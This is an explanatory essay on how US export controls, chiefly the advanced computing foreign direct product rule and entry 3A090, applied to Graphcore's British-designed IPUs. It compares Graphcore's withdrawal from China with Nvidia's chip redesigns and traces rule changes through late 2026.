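US law applied to Graphcore's IPUs because of the software and machines used to make them, even though the company was British and the chips could go from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese data centre without entering the United States. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule, which BIS created in October 2022 along with entry 3A090, brings a foreign-made chip under the EAR if the chip meets one test of origin and performance and another of destination.

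### Applying the rule to an IPU

BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, as in force in November 2024, set out two ways a chip can have a sufficient link to US technology. The chip can be the "direct product" of listed software or technology that is itself under the EAR, or it can come from a factory that is, or has a "major component" that is, the direct product of listed US technology or software.

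The design software alone probably brings the IPU under the US rules. Engineers cannot lay out a chip with tens of billions of transistors by hand, so they use programs that turn a description of the circuit into a physical layout and check it for errors. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, dominate this market along with Siemens EDA, which grew out of an American company. Graphcore is not known to have published a full list of its design tools, but it very likely used at least one of the three. The software does not have to be sensitive, because BIS's list includes categories such as 3D991, which covers fairly ordinary programs that exporters can send to most countries without a licence.

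A chip designed without American software can still fall under the rules because of the equipment in the factory that makes it. BIS defines a major component of a factory as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential machine is enough. That machine can come from a third country if its maker relied on the listed US technology. TSMC, which made every IPU, uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and no factory making comparable chips is known to operate without American technology.

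These origins matter only if the chip also falls under 3A090 or one of a few related entries. Graphcore depended on American tools just as much in 2022 as in 2023, but its chips were apparently outside 3A090 until the October 2023 rule changed the entry, so the foreign direct product rule had not applied to them.

The destination test depends on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company can't avoid the test by not asking where its chips are going. Graphcore almost certainly knew that chips sold through Digital China, its master distributor in China, were going there. The test also covers a chip that another firm will build into a computer bound for a listed country, such as a C600 card sold to a server maker elsewhere.

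In October 2022 the rule's listed destination was China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to three groups of countries, including Russia and much of the Middle East and Central Asia, but exempted members of two groups of allies and partners. The rule also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the company was only an intermediary.

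BIS extended the destination test to all countries in January 2025. It has kept that change, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Not every sale needs a licence, however. The sale of a Bow processor to a German university would now be subject to US export law, but the university could normally buy it without a licence.

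### What a foreign company can do

A company in Graphcore's position can apply for a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that an application takes about half an hour to fill in, which can hardly include classifying a chip and investigating its buyer. The bigger problem in November 2023 was that BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. In principle, Graphcore could instead export the GC200 and the C600 under the notification exception, but BIS could still object.

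Graphcore could not realistically avoid American inputs. It would have had to replace its design software, find a factory that used no listed US technology, and redesign the processor for that factory's process. Few companies could afford this, and Graphcore, which needed new funding by May 2024, could not.

Graphcore could also have made a slower chip. An IPU with the GC200's area of 823 square millimetres would fall outside the 2023 version of 3A090 if its TPP were just under 2,400. That allows about 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 40 per cent less than the GC200, 46 per cent less than the C600 and 57 per cent less than Bow. Graphcore could have disabled some cores, but each core has its own memory, which would probably have been disabled too. It could instead have locked the clock at a lower speed, but that would have slowed the on-chip memory, the IPU's main attraction.

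The remaining option was to leave, and Graphcore took it.

### How other companies responded

Nvidia redesigned its chips twice, and the controls were the stated reason both times. After the October 2022 rule it sold China the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, followed by the H800. The October 2023 rule covered both chips. Nvidia then produced the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, which put it just outside 3A090. The H20 was roughly 85 per cent slower at arithmetic than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of the time, but it had more memory and could read it faster. That made it useful for running finished models, where fetching numbers from memory often takes longer than calculating with them.

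In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that its redesigned chip, the H20, needed a licence too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

US export rules also apply to chip designs leaving China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to export certain advanced designs from China if a Chinese-headquartered company had developed them with software subject to the EAR. It advised recipients abroad to check that the licence existed, because they could not lawfully proceed with technology exported without one. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended production of advanced chips for Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI processors, to comply with the US rules. TSMC had reportedly not yet determined whether the chips met the thresholds, so it seems to have acted out of caution.

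The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm, the British chip designer, would not sell its most powerful server designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because it expected the American and British governments to refuse export licences. About a year later, Arm cut more than 70 software engineering jobs in China. It described the cuts as a restructuring to give local developers more direct support and did not attribute them to export controls.

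Alphawave, a London-listed company that designs the circuits chips use to exchange data, moved its business away from China and missed its 2023 revenue guidance. The controls may have contributed to both, but a company changing its customers and products can miss a forecast for many other reasons, so Alphawave is the weakest of these cases as evidence of what the rules cost.

### Why Nvidia redesigned and Graphcore did not

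Nvidia had far more money at stake than Graphcore. It said in November 2023 that China and the other affected destinations had supplied about 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue, the same share that Toon gave for China at Graphcore. That share was worth roughly $3 billion in a single quarter to Nvidia and probably less than $1 million a year to Graphcore.

Limiting the clock of an existing IPU might not have cost much, so engineering expense is only part of the explanation. Graphcore would also have needed customers willing to convert their software for a much slower chip, whereas Nvidia's Chinese customers could run their existing GPU programs on a weaker Nvidia chip. The H20 also had plenty of fast memory to make up for its slow arithmetic, while a slowed IPU would still have had only 900 megabytes on the chip. Nvidia could also afford to lose a product line when Washington changed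 the rules again. Graphcore has not explained its decision publicly, but even a company in better financial health might reasonably have made the same one.

### The dispute over rules that apply abroad

The argument for covering foreign chips is that controls on American companies alone would mostly move the business elsewhere. If Nvidia cannot sell a chip to a Chinese laboratory but a British company can sell an equivalent, the laboratory still gets its computing power and Nvidia loses the sale. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress relayed a constituent's view that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared concerns about unilateral controls that create "an unlevel playing field for U.S. products and companies".

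Toon had hoped that Graphcore would gain from the restrictions on Nvidia's sales in China, which supports the case for covering foreign chipmakers, because the rule is meant to prevent this kind of substitution. Exempting British chips would also have given American companies a reason to move their design work abroad. But the IPU was a poor substitute in practice, and Graphcore's sales stayed tiny even in the year when the controls apparently did not cover its chips. Stopping those sales can have done little for American security, although BIS could hardly have exempted companies on the grounds that they sold little.

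The rule can't close the gap completely. One commenter said the 2022 controls had significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might try to fill new gaps in the market, and said it had aimed the controls at key items China did not make. That defence will weaken as Chinese companies learn to make those items.

Opponents of the rule object to its effects on companies outside the United States. One commenter said that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. Smaller companies, and even large foreign ones, might unknowingly break it or "over-comply" by giving up legitimate trade. Another commenter counted tens of millions of products, programs and pieces of technology that companies would have to check or mark. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could follow its rules,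 but it simplified the 3A090 calculation and added warning signs to help companies recognise foreign-made products subject to the EAR.

Over-compliance may explain part of Graphcore's withdrawal, since two of its products apparently qualified for the notification exception, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Other commenters wanted more time. BIS gave companies 30 days before most of the 2023 rule took effect, arguing that a longer delay would let Chinese buyers build up stocks. That reason is sensible, but the deadline is hard on a small company that has to reconsider a whole market. Commenters also warned that a unilateral approach "alienates allies and trading partners". BIS replied that it regularly reviewed the controls and discussed them with allies, but it did not say what an allied company should get in return for lost sales.

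American law gives BIS little reason to consider that loss. As another commenter pointed out, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the government is to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy. A British company's lost revenue counts only if the loss also hurts the United States. The strongest objection to the rule seems to be that Graphcore had to follow it even though the agency that wrote it answered to another country's voters. Fairness to Nvidia justifies applying the same limits to Graphcore, but not leaving Graphcore's government without a say in them.

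The British government does not appear to have objected publicly to the rule or to its effect on Graphcore. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid British companies to comply with foreign trade measures that damage British interests, as they did in 1982 in response to American controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. There is no sign that ministers considered doing this for AI chips. Such an order would have done little for Graphcore anyway, because TSMC and the software suppliers would still have had to obey US law.

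Britain moved closer to the American approach in April 2024, when it introduced its own export controls on quantum computers and some semiconductor technology. This suggests that the government accepts the general case for restricting sensitive technology, but it is not an endorsement of American jurisdiction over British chips.

### The rules in December 2026

The main thresholds in 3A090 appear unchanged since October 2023, but BIS has added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a GPU, as a separate part of the entry. The licensing changes matter most to a foreign chipmaker.

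In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the United States. BIS put the change into its rules on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to their DRAM, the working memory outside the processor. Chips below these limits still need a licence.

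Graphcore's Bow chip would meet the performance limit, since its total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,600 is roughly a quarter of the maximum, and an IPU makes little use of DRAM. But the BIS rule applies only to exports from the United States. License applications to ship the same chip to China from Taiwan or Britain still face a presumption of denial. The licensing policy therefore depends on where the shipment starts, even though the technical thresholds are the same for American and foreign chips.

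A foreign company could send its chips through the United States first. Nvidia has to do much the same, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) concludes that foreign-made chips would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff on entering the United States.

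The remaining conditions favour companies with a large American business. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that its Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them. Nvidia's American sales are large enough that it could still export a great many chips under the cap. Graphcore's worldwide revenue was about $4 million in 2023, so a company of its size could sell little in China.

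BIS expected the change to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year. China may reduce the effect further. Covington noted reports in January 2026 that the Chinese government had told several companies it would not approve H200 imports, except in cases such as university research.

Washington has been stricter about Chinese companies operating abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to their foreign subsidiaries. It did so to settle doubts left by the withdrawal of another rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) adds that the requirement covers computers containing the stricter category of chips, which would include a Bow machine.

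The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS reviews applications case by case. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 2,140 Bow processors, or 33 of Graphcore's 64-processor systems. Renting out computing time, as Graphcore once planned to do, therefore no longer lets a company avoid the controls if it wants large Chinese customers.

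The same rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts sales to companies with American headquarters or parents if the seller reports them. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore buy a Bow processor without a licence, but a British competitor there needs one. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

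Since January 2025, chip manufacturers and packagers, including those outside the United States, have also had to presume that many advanced chips belong in 3A090's stricter category unless the designer has an approved status or they can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. Graphcore is British and its owner Japanese, so the change should not affect it directly, but it has already caused concern in South Korea. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that Samsung's contract chipmaking business and local packaging companies could suffer from losing a faster route for handling orders from third countries.
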